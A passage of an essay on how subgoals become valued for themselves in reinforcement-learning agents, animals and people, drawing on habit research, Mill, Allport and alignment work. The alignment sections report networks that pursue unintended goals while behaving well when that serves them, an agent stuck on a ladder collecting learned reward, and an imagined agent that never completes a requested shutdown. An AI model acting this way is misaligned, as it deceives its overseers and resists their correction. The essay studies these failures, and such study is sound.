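Rigoli infers that the visual cue is partly a means to food and partly valuable in itself, while the tone's value no longer depends on food. A stale value could explain the same pattern. The animals may have looked one step ahead from the visual cue to the food, and so noticed that the food had lost its value. The tone had acquired its value from the visual cue earlier, and nothing since then had lowered it. Persistence would then be more likely for subgoals further from the reward. Alternatively, the tone may have triggered the response directly, without the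 animals valuing it. Rigoli notes that no one has tested whether animals will work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its value.

Experiments with brain lesions give another reason to separate the two kinds of value. In one that Rigoli discusses, K. A. Burke and colleagues damaged the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. Their results suggest that this region links a signal to the food it predicts but does not store the signal's own value. Many other studies have found brain regions involved in conditioned reinforcement, but they did not devalue the food, so they can't show whether an animal wants the signal as a means to the food.

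The amount of training may matter too. Rats with little training usually stop pressing a lever for food when the food loses its value, but rats with a lot of training often continue. Rigoli expects that this could also be true of conditioned reinforcement, but researchers haven't tested it. A habit that forms only after long training would be consistent with a stored value that gradually takes over from planning.

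### Sequences that run to the end

Habits may also persist because of the way animals group actions. Dezfouli and Balleine proposed in *Habits, Action Sequences and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that habits are sequences of actions that the brain treats as single units. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, who may treat putting a teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea as one action, "make tea". Once the person chooses this action, the steps follow automatically.

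According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, the decision-maker assigns a value to the whole sequence, so the outcomes of the steps inside it don't affect the choice. The steps then run in order without feedback from their individual results, which engineers call open-loop control.

Open-loop execution is a stronger commitment than call-and-return execution. Under call-and-return, the key option's policy still responds to the agent's position, so the agent corrects its course if it slips into a neighbouring cell. An open-loop version of the option would be four moves west, and after a slip the agent would make the remaining moves anyway and miss the key.

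In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) compared this hierarchical account, in which planning chooses between single actions and whole sequences, with a flat account. In the flat account, habits are single actions that people choose according to the actions' stored values, and a separate mechanism decides at each stage whether habit or planning controls the next action.

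Dezfouli and Balleine used a task with two decisions in a row. If the two actions form a sequence, a habitual first action should lead to a habitual second one. The flat account predicts no such link. A person running a sequence should also sometimes make the second choice that suited the situation they expected, even if the first action led to a different situation. The researchers found evidence of sequences in people's choices and reaction times, and hierarchical models fitted the behaviour better than flat ones.

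This is the closest counterpart in people to an option that runs without interruption. But a sequence of two choices ends quickly, and the person can then choose again. Running the sequence to its end doesn't explain why someone would start it again after learning that its result is worthless. On the hierarchical account, a person selects the sequence by planning, and the planning leaves out only the outcomes inside the sequence. A person who knows that the tea has gone bad should therefore stop choosing to make tea, though they may finish making the current cup. If they start again the next day, the sequence itself must have a stale value, or something else must make them choose it.

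A sequence's control over behaviour may also depend on the time available. In some trials in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, people can either continue a learned sequence or pursue the current goal. The study suggests presenting several of these conflicts in a row, because people may then rely less on the sequence. If they do, they can adjust their commitment to it with experience, much as a learned termination condition can change.

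### Choosing a goal by habit

An agent may also plan carefully towards a goal that it chose without planning. In *Habitual Control of Goal Selection in Humans* (2015), Cushman and Morris proposed and tested the idea that people sometimes choose a goal by its stored value, which takes little effort, and then plan how to reach it.

Cushman and Morris gave people a task in which actions usually led to a particular intermediate state but occasionally led to a different one. Suppose someone chooses an action to reach state X, ends up in state Z by accident, and wins money there. The next trial offers a different action that also leads to X. If the person plans, they have learned something about Z but have no new reason to want X. If they store values only for single actions, the win makes the old action more attractive but not the new one. If they store values for goals, the win raises the value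 of aiming for X, which makes them more likely to choose the new action. People's choices showed this last pattern.

If an agent finds a new route to the key when a wall blocks the old one, it is planning its route. But the stored value that made it choose the key may date from when the chest was full. Skilful pursuit of a subgoal is therefore no evidence that the agent has recently checked whether the subgoal is worth pursuing. To test whether it has, an experimenter must change the value of the goal separately from the route.

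The experiment shows that people can assign credit to the wrong goal, which is different from persisting with a goal they know to be useless. It also measures an effect from one trial to the next, and people can correct the stored value on each further trial.

### When the levels disagree

In the cases so far, the agent as a whole either valued the subgoal too highly or could not act on a correct value. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, propose that different levels of a hierarchy can value the same action differently. With this model, they aim to explain why people with an addiction may keep seeking a drug while reporting that it has little value to them.

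The model represents an action at several levels of detail, from abstract plans, such as getting the drug, to single movements. Learning is faster at the abstract levels because they have fewer steps to evaluate. Each level learns faster by using the value from the level above as a guide when it completes the last step of a plan. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain passes this information through dopamine connections that run from the ventral to the dorsal striatum.

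Addictive drugs also raise dopamine directly. The model represents this as a constant $D$ added to the prediction error. In the simplest case, where two neighbouring levels receive the same reward, the lower level makes the update

$$Q_{\text{lower}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{lower}} + \alpha\left[\,Q_{\text{upper}} + D - Q_{\text{lower}}\,\right]$$

The value stops changing when $Q_{\text{lower}} = Q_{\text{upper}} + D$. The drug's value at each level is therefore $D$ points higher than at the level above. Food has no such direct effect, so $D$ is 0 and its value is the same at all levels.

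In the paper's simulations, the value of seeking food settles at 10 before a punishment of 16 is added. The table shows the effect with four levels and a $D$ of 5, assuming that the drug's value at the top level is also 10.

| Level | Food | Food with punishment | Drug | Drug with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (abstract plan) | 10 | −6 | 10 | −6 |
| Second | 10 | −6 | 15 | −1 |
| Third | 10 | −6 | 20 | 4 |
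| Bottom (movements) | 10 | −6 | 25 | 9 |

With punishment, the top level correctly rejects the drug, but the bottom level still favours it. In the model, the level with the most certain estimates controls what the agent does. The abstract levels are more certain early in training because they learn faster, and the detailed levels take over later because they can eventually estimate values more precisely.

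Punishment therefore stops the agent from taking the drug if it comes early, before the lower levels have learned to value the drug highly. After long use, the same punishment has little effect. Keramati and Gutkin point out that this matches experiments in which animals ignored punishment only after taking a drug for a long time. The model may also explain relapse. Control may return to the abstract levels during treatment while the lower levels keep their high values, which can then guide behaviour again under stress.

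The constant $D$ acts like a leaked pseudo-reward because it enters the values that determine choice. Unlike Dietterich's contamination, which spreads from a subtask up to its parent, the bias from $D$ builds up from the top of the hierarchy down. It also comes from the drug's effect on dopamine, not from a reward someone attached to a subgoal to train a skill. The model therefore shows how a hierarchy can sustain behaviour even when the values at its top level weigh against it, but it doesn't explain how an ordinary means comes to be valued for itself. In the model, natural rewards don't produce a lasting mismatch between the values at different levels.

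As with other leaks, the prediction error is zero once the values have settled. Evidence for this comes from blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the outcome. Experiments have found blocking with drugs as well as with food, which suggests that the error falls to zero with drugs too. In earlier models of addiction, drugs always produce a positive error, so animals should keep learning about new cues.

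Measurements of dopamine in rats also fit the model. Willuhn and colleagues recorded responses to cocaine cues over three weeks. The response appeared early in the ventral striatum. It appeared in the dorsolateral striatum only after extensive training, and didn't develop there if the ventral striatum on the same side was damaged. This supports the idea that learning passes from one region to the other. But Keramati and Gutkin designed the model to account for such findings, and these measurements were already available when they published it, so this was not an independent test. The rats also hadn't taken cocaine for long enough to become insensitive to punishment.

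A stronger test would pair cocaine with a severe punishment after extensive training. The model predicts that the dopamine response to the cue will soon fall below its baseline in the ventral striatum but stay above it in the dorsolateral striatum, even after many pairings. If the dorsolateral response instead reflected an outdated value, it should fall more slowly than the ventral one but eventually drop below baseline too. The prediction assumes that the brain treats punishment as negative reward, which is disputed, so it could fail because that assumption is wrong rather than because the rest of the model is.

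## When a means has become an end

An agent can keep pursuing a useless subgoal without valuing it for itself. *terminal vs instrumental*, an article on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes valuing something for itself from valuing it as a means by what the preference depends on. People get into a car because they expect it to take them somewhere, so their preference depends on what happens later. Someone who enjoys eating chocolate needs no later benefit to want it. Writers on AI usually call valuing something for itself "terminal" value, while philosophers call it "final" value.

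By this definition, the key has terminal value inside the key option, because the pseudo-reward doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. But the policy over options determines whether the option runs at all. We still need to explain how the agent as a whole could come to give terminal value to something it once wanted only as a means.

### Money, virtue and habit

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave an early and influential account in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people seem to want other things for their own sake. Money, he says, is originally no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles", and its worth lies in what it buys. Yet the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires for what it can buy fade. Mill explains this by association.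 Someone who has often used money to obtain pleasures comes to take pleasure in having it. Money has then become "part of the end", an ingredient of that person's happiness like music or health.

Mill defends this, arguing that life would have few sources of happiness if things that at first only led to pleasure could not become pleasures themselves. He thinks people should love virtue for itself even when it fails to bring the good results that make it a virtue, because this attitude does the most for general happiness. The habit of fetching the key has a similar defence, since it can help with many tasks even though it wastes some trips.

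One objection is that a coin can't be part of a feeling. The miser's happiness includes the pleasure of having coins, not the coins themselves, which then seem to be a means to that pleasure. Mill can answer that the miser isn't after the pleasure as a further result, because in Mill's view desiring a thing for itself and finding the thought of it pleasant are the same fact. On this view, a person can have something as an end only if they feel pleasure in it now, or pain at going without it. According to Mill, a person who felt neither about virtue would want it only for its other benefits.

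Mill accepts that some people persist in a purpose after their pleasure in it has faded, and he attributes this to habit. The will begins as a product of desire but can become independent of it, so that people keep doing what they no longer desire for its own sake. They may do so without noticing, or even against their considered preference, as with harmful indulgences. Mill adds that we can't presume something is good in itself because it results from habit. On his view, then, persistence alone can't show whether a means has become an end, since a miser who saves merely from habit may hoard as much as one who loves money.

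### Motives that outlive their origin

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued more generally that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but become self-sustaining and no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and later became a wealthy banker. He no longer needs the wages, but he longs for the sea as much as ever. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money.

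Allport also cites experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it after eating their fill. Rats trained on a long path kept using it for a while after they had learned a shorter one. In a third study, the experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid, and the rats cleaned their ears more often. A month after the study began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them a great deal.

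This evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. The rats eventually stopped taking the long path, as they would if a stale value or a habit had kept them on it. Allport also notes that the third study leaves open whether the ear-cleaning was permanent.

Allport also discusses the psychologist William McDougall's objection that if practice could turn a means into a motive, the most practised skills should have the most driving force, but people normally walk or dress for some other purpose. Allport concedes that a perfected skill loses its force, and restricts his principle to skills and interests that are still incomplete. A child who is learning to walk does it for the sake of walking, and a scholar always has more to learn. The restriction also fits the case of money, since a miser can always have more. It fits the rats less well, because they had already learned the habits they kept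 performing. It would also exclude the key option, which a trained agent carries out perfectly.

The main objection to Allport is that a hidden present reward may sustain the behaviour after the original one has gone. The banker may miss the company of a crew, and the workman may want to avoid feeling ashamed. Sailing and careful work would then still be means to an end, but a different one. Mill's theory implies that some present pleasure or pain always motivates the behaviour.

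Some behaviourists held that stray cues revive old behaviour, as when a warm June day makes an angler want to go fishing. Allport replies that cues alone don't explain why an interest overcomes obstacles and suppresses rival impulses. He also rejects egoism, the doctrine that people act only for their own benefit, as either superficial or "a useless redundancy".

The charge of redundancy applies to the hidden-reward objection too. If any satisfaction can count as the hidden reward, no behaviour could be evidence against it. To make the objection testable, a critic has to name a reward that the person could also get in another way. If the banker misses company, good company on land should end his longing. If only sailing ends it, the satisfaction comes from sailing itself, and sailing is no longer a means. Allport's examples don't include such a check, so the objection undermines them as evidence,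 but it doesn't refute his principle.

### What training leaves behind

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described how training a network on one objective can produce a network that pursues a different one. This can happen because training responds only to what the network does, and two objectives may lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Arghal and colleagues cite this work in warning that a system with the wrong goals may also behave well when good behaviour serves those goals. So if an agent leaves a useless key alone in a test, that doesn't prove it always will.

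Reward changes a network's parameters so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely to recur. The trained network may therefore come to pursue chests, keys or anything else that regularly preceded reward as ends in themselves, and it need not represent reward at all. An experimenter could test whether an agent pursues chests or reward by letting it choose between opening a chest with the reward signal switched off and receiving the signal with the chest still closed. A language model is more likely than a maze-running network to pursue the signal, because it has learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins.

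The keys-and-chests mazes may not be a case of a means becoming an end. Keys were a means from the designers' point of view, but if the network was drawn to keys themselves from early in training, it never valued them as a means. Mill's miser first wanted money for what it could buy and only later for itself. To show that a network had changed in the same way, researchers would have to test copies saved at different stages of training and find that an earlier copy ignored spare keys and a later one collected them.

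*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether language models value some states as means to others. It uses 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two end states. In one of them, the first starting state has a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the second has a 20% chance. If a model values the good ending at 10 and the bad one at 0, and values the starting states purely as means, it should rate them 7 and 2. The paper finds the end-state rewards that best reproduce a model's ratings and measures the remaining mismatch. It reports that the ratings fit this pattern increasingly well as models improve, and concludes that the models value some outcomes instrumentally. Testing for persistence would also require lowering the 70% to 20% and checking whether the rating falls from 7 to 2.

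### Goals that come with constraints

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that an agent pursues a means differently from an end. A person whose only aim in life is to bake one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if the oven melts while they are out buying cocoa, that is a disaster, because they still need it to bake the cake. An instrumental goal therefore comes with implicit constraints against spoiling the rest of the plan. In a restaurant kitchen, these constraints extend to the other chefs' work, so a chef should leave the eggs where the others can find them.

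An option trained only on a pseudo-reward lacks these constraints. Suppose a shortcut reaches the key in 2 steps instead of 4 but wrecks the chest, which would otherwise yield a reward of 20. With a pseudo-reward of 10, the subgoal value is 8 for the shortcut and 6 for the ordinary walk, so the option takes the shortcut. For the task, the shortcut is worth −2 − 1 = −3, compared with 8 for the walk. The option disregards the chest and in that sense treats the key as a terminal goal, even though the agent runs the option only as a means. The reward-respecting options of Sutton and colleagues would take the ordinary walk if their features record whether the chest is intact, because their stopping value includes the estimated value of the rest of the state.

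One commenter on the post stresses that the part of the agent that seeks the terminal goal must also be able to abort or modify its subgoals, since pursuing money, for example, is fine only until it damages the ends it was supposed to serve. The constraints don't provide this ability. An agent that walks to the key for an empty chest breaks nothing and gets in nobody's way, but it still loses 8 points.

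Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an agent needs terminal goals at all. It could have only instrumental goals and respect the resources that most plans require. They hope this would make it corrigible, meaning roughly that it would not obstruct people and would let them see and correct what it does. Several commenters have doubts. The chefs may cooperate because they already share an overall aim, rather than because of any special property of instrumental goals. The argument may also fail in conflicts, where destroying an opponent's resources can be useful. And the constraints protect only those whose needs resemble the agent's, just as kitchen rules do little for cockroaches. The proposal also makes it harder to deal with subgoals that outlast their use, because an agent with no higher goal has no standard for judging when a subgoal has become useless.

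### A small reward for a means

Designers can also turn a means into an end by mistake, through the reward they give. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a task with three states that never ends:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. The agent can try to move on, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$.
- Success takes it to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal.
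- The goal gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1, a full cycle earns 101, or about 0.99 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average, because of an error of only 2 in a problem where the goal is worth 100.

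Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant,

$$\hat r(s) = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V(s)$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the value of a state under the best policy and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. They prove that however small $\beta$ is, as long as it stays above some fixed positive number, the agent gets stuck in the instrumental state if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

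Conflation can arise when an algorithm learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. A common method assumes that people compare stretches of behaviour only by the reward within each stretch, although people also consider where each one leads. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and link all the states, the method learns $V$ plus a constant given enough data, so $\beta$ is 1.

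Marklund and colleagues find a real example in earlier experiments on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to get a key. One agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward on the ladder indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. They also imagine an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the learned reward favours steps towards shutting down, the agent may keep taking such steps and never shut down.

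These agents correctly maximize the reward they were given. The ladder still leads to the key, so they have not overlooked a means losing its use. The confusion of means and ends is in the reward function, so the top rung may be an end for these agents without ever having been a means for them.

### The argument from pseudo-rewards

The case for saying that a hierarchical agent has come to value a subgoal for itself can be put in five steps:

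1. Training rewards the agent directly for reaching the subgoal.
2. That reward enters the values by which the agent chooses what to do.
3. The task changes so that the subgoal no longer helps, and the agent knows this.
4. The agent continues to pursue the subgoal.
5. Therefore, the agent values the subgoal for itself.

Step 2 fails in a well-built hierarchy such as MAXQ-Q, because the values that the parent task uses don't include the pseudo-reward. If such an agent still fetches the key, something else must be the cause, such as a stale value or an inability to interrupt, and step 5 doesn't follow. Even when step 2 holds, step 4 isn't certain, because the agent continues only if the leaked reward outweighs what it loses by taking the detour.

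Steps 1 and 2 can both hold when a designer trains one network, with a single policy and a single value function, on the sum of a key reward and a chest reward. The network doesn't estimate the two rewards separately, so the key reward counts towards every choice unless it cancels out, as in potential-based shaping.

The network in the keys-and-chests mazes is a less direct case. It received no reward for keys, so step 1 is false as stated, but a weaker version is true because training strengthened key-collecting whenever it helped the agent open chests. Without a key reward to influence the network's choices, step 2 has to become a claim about what those choices depend on. They could depend on the keys themselves or on what the network predicts the keys will lead to, and collecting spare keys is compatible with either.

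### Telling an end from its look-alikes

An experimenter can rule out the other explanations by meeting four conditions at once. In the key example, they would look like this:

| Condition | How to arrange it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows of the change | Tell it that the chest is empty, and check that it no longer goes to the chest when it has the key | Ignorance |
| Switching is free | Start it near the key with no option running | Commitment to an option, or a cost of switching |
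| It has had enough experience | Let it explore with the chest always empty until its estimates settle | Stale values, or a habit that suits mostly full chests |
| Reaching the subgoal has a price | Place the key so that fetching it costs extra steps | A mere tie-break between equally good routes |

The first condition needs a separate check because an agent may receive information without using it. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it has sold out. Someone who drove there anyway might have forgotten this. An agent that fetches the key and then walks past the chest to the exit has clearly taken into account that the chest is empty.

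The experimenter can learn most by varying how much reward the agent must give up to get the key, and a toll should have the same effect as distance. From 2 steps away, where the detour reduces reward by 4, an agent that values the key at 6 should still go if the toll is 1, but not if it is 3. A consistent threshold would show that the agent weighs the key against other things it values. If the agent goes whenever the key is close and ignores the toll, the key is more likely to be a distraction.

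Two further tests check for a hidden reward and a fixed routine. If picking up the key also makes a pleasant sound, the experimenter can play the sound at the start and see whether the agent still wants the key. The experimenter can also block the usual path to see whether the agent finds another, which it couldn't do if it were only repeating a fixed sequence of movements. But finding a new path doesn't prove that the agent has reconsidered the goal, since people can plan carefully towards a goal they chose by habit.

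An agent could meet most of these conditions and still not value the key. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes took a useless key, but it had no series of episodes in which to learn that keys had become useless, and its instructions may have misled it.

### Is a value that will not update an error?

A sceptic may object that such tests can never reveal an end. On this view, the agent fetches the key because it stores a number that used to be right and has not been updated, which is an error rather than an end.

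The sceptic is right that a stale option value is not an end. An option value is by definition an estimate of task reward, so a stored value of 8 is false when the true value is −5. An end can't be false in this way, because someone who prefers the sea to the land isn't predicting anything. The stale value remains an error even if the agent never explores and so never corrects it.

Wrong values can even support each other. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post pictures an agent without terminal goals as wanting A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. If moving between the two brings no reward or cost, their values must satisfy

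$$V(A) = \gamma\,V(B), \qquad V(B) = \gamma\,V(A)$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, each round trip between A and B multiplies their values by 0.81, so only zero satisfies both equations. Without discounting, any number satisfies them if A and B share it. If A and B were each worth 10 when B also led to a reward, they can stay at 10 after the reward is gone, and going back and forth between them will never correct the values. Neither A nor B is an end, because the agent would lose its reason to pursue A if it learned that A no longer led to B.

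The sceptic's reply doesn't work for a leaked pseudo-reward. The designer has made a mistake, but once the agent's estimates have settled, none of its predictions is wrong. The same is true of the agent on the ladder. The sceptic can call these values errors only by comparing them with the true task reward, which the values no longer estimate.

A network trained as a whole is harder to judge, because no part of it is marked as an estimate of task reward. If learning that chests are empty makes the network pursue keys less, even gradually, it was treating keys as a means, and the delay was an error. If information about chests makes no difference at any stage, keys are better described as an end. Fading interest alone doesn't show that something was a means, since people also tire of things they enjoy for their own sake. The rats that worked for a signal after the food it signalled had become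 repellent are closer to the sceptic's account, since the value of such signals does seem to fade when no food follows.

A value can be an end even if it began as a means or a mistake. Allport observes that tracing a phobia back to its cause often fails to remove it, and a miser may know why he started saving and still hoard. By the definition in *terminal vs instrumental*, an agent with a lasting leak already values the key as an end, because its preference no longer depends on what the key leads to. Mill would also require the agent to take pleasure in having the key or to suffer from not having it, and none of the tests above could establish that.
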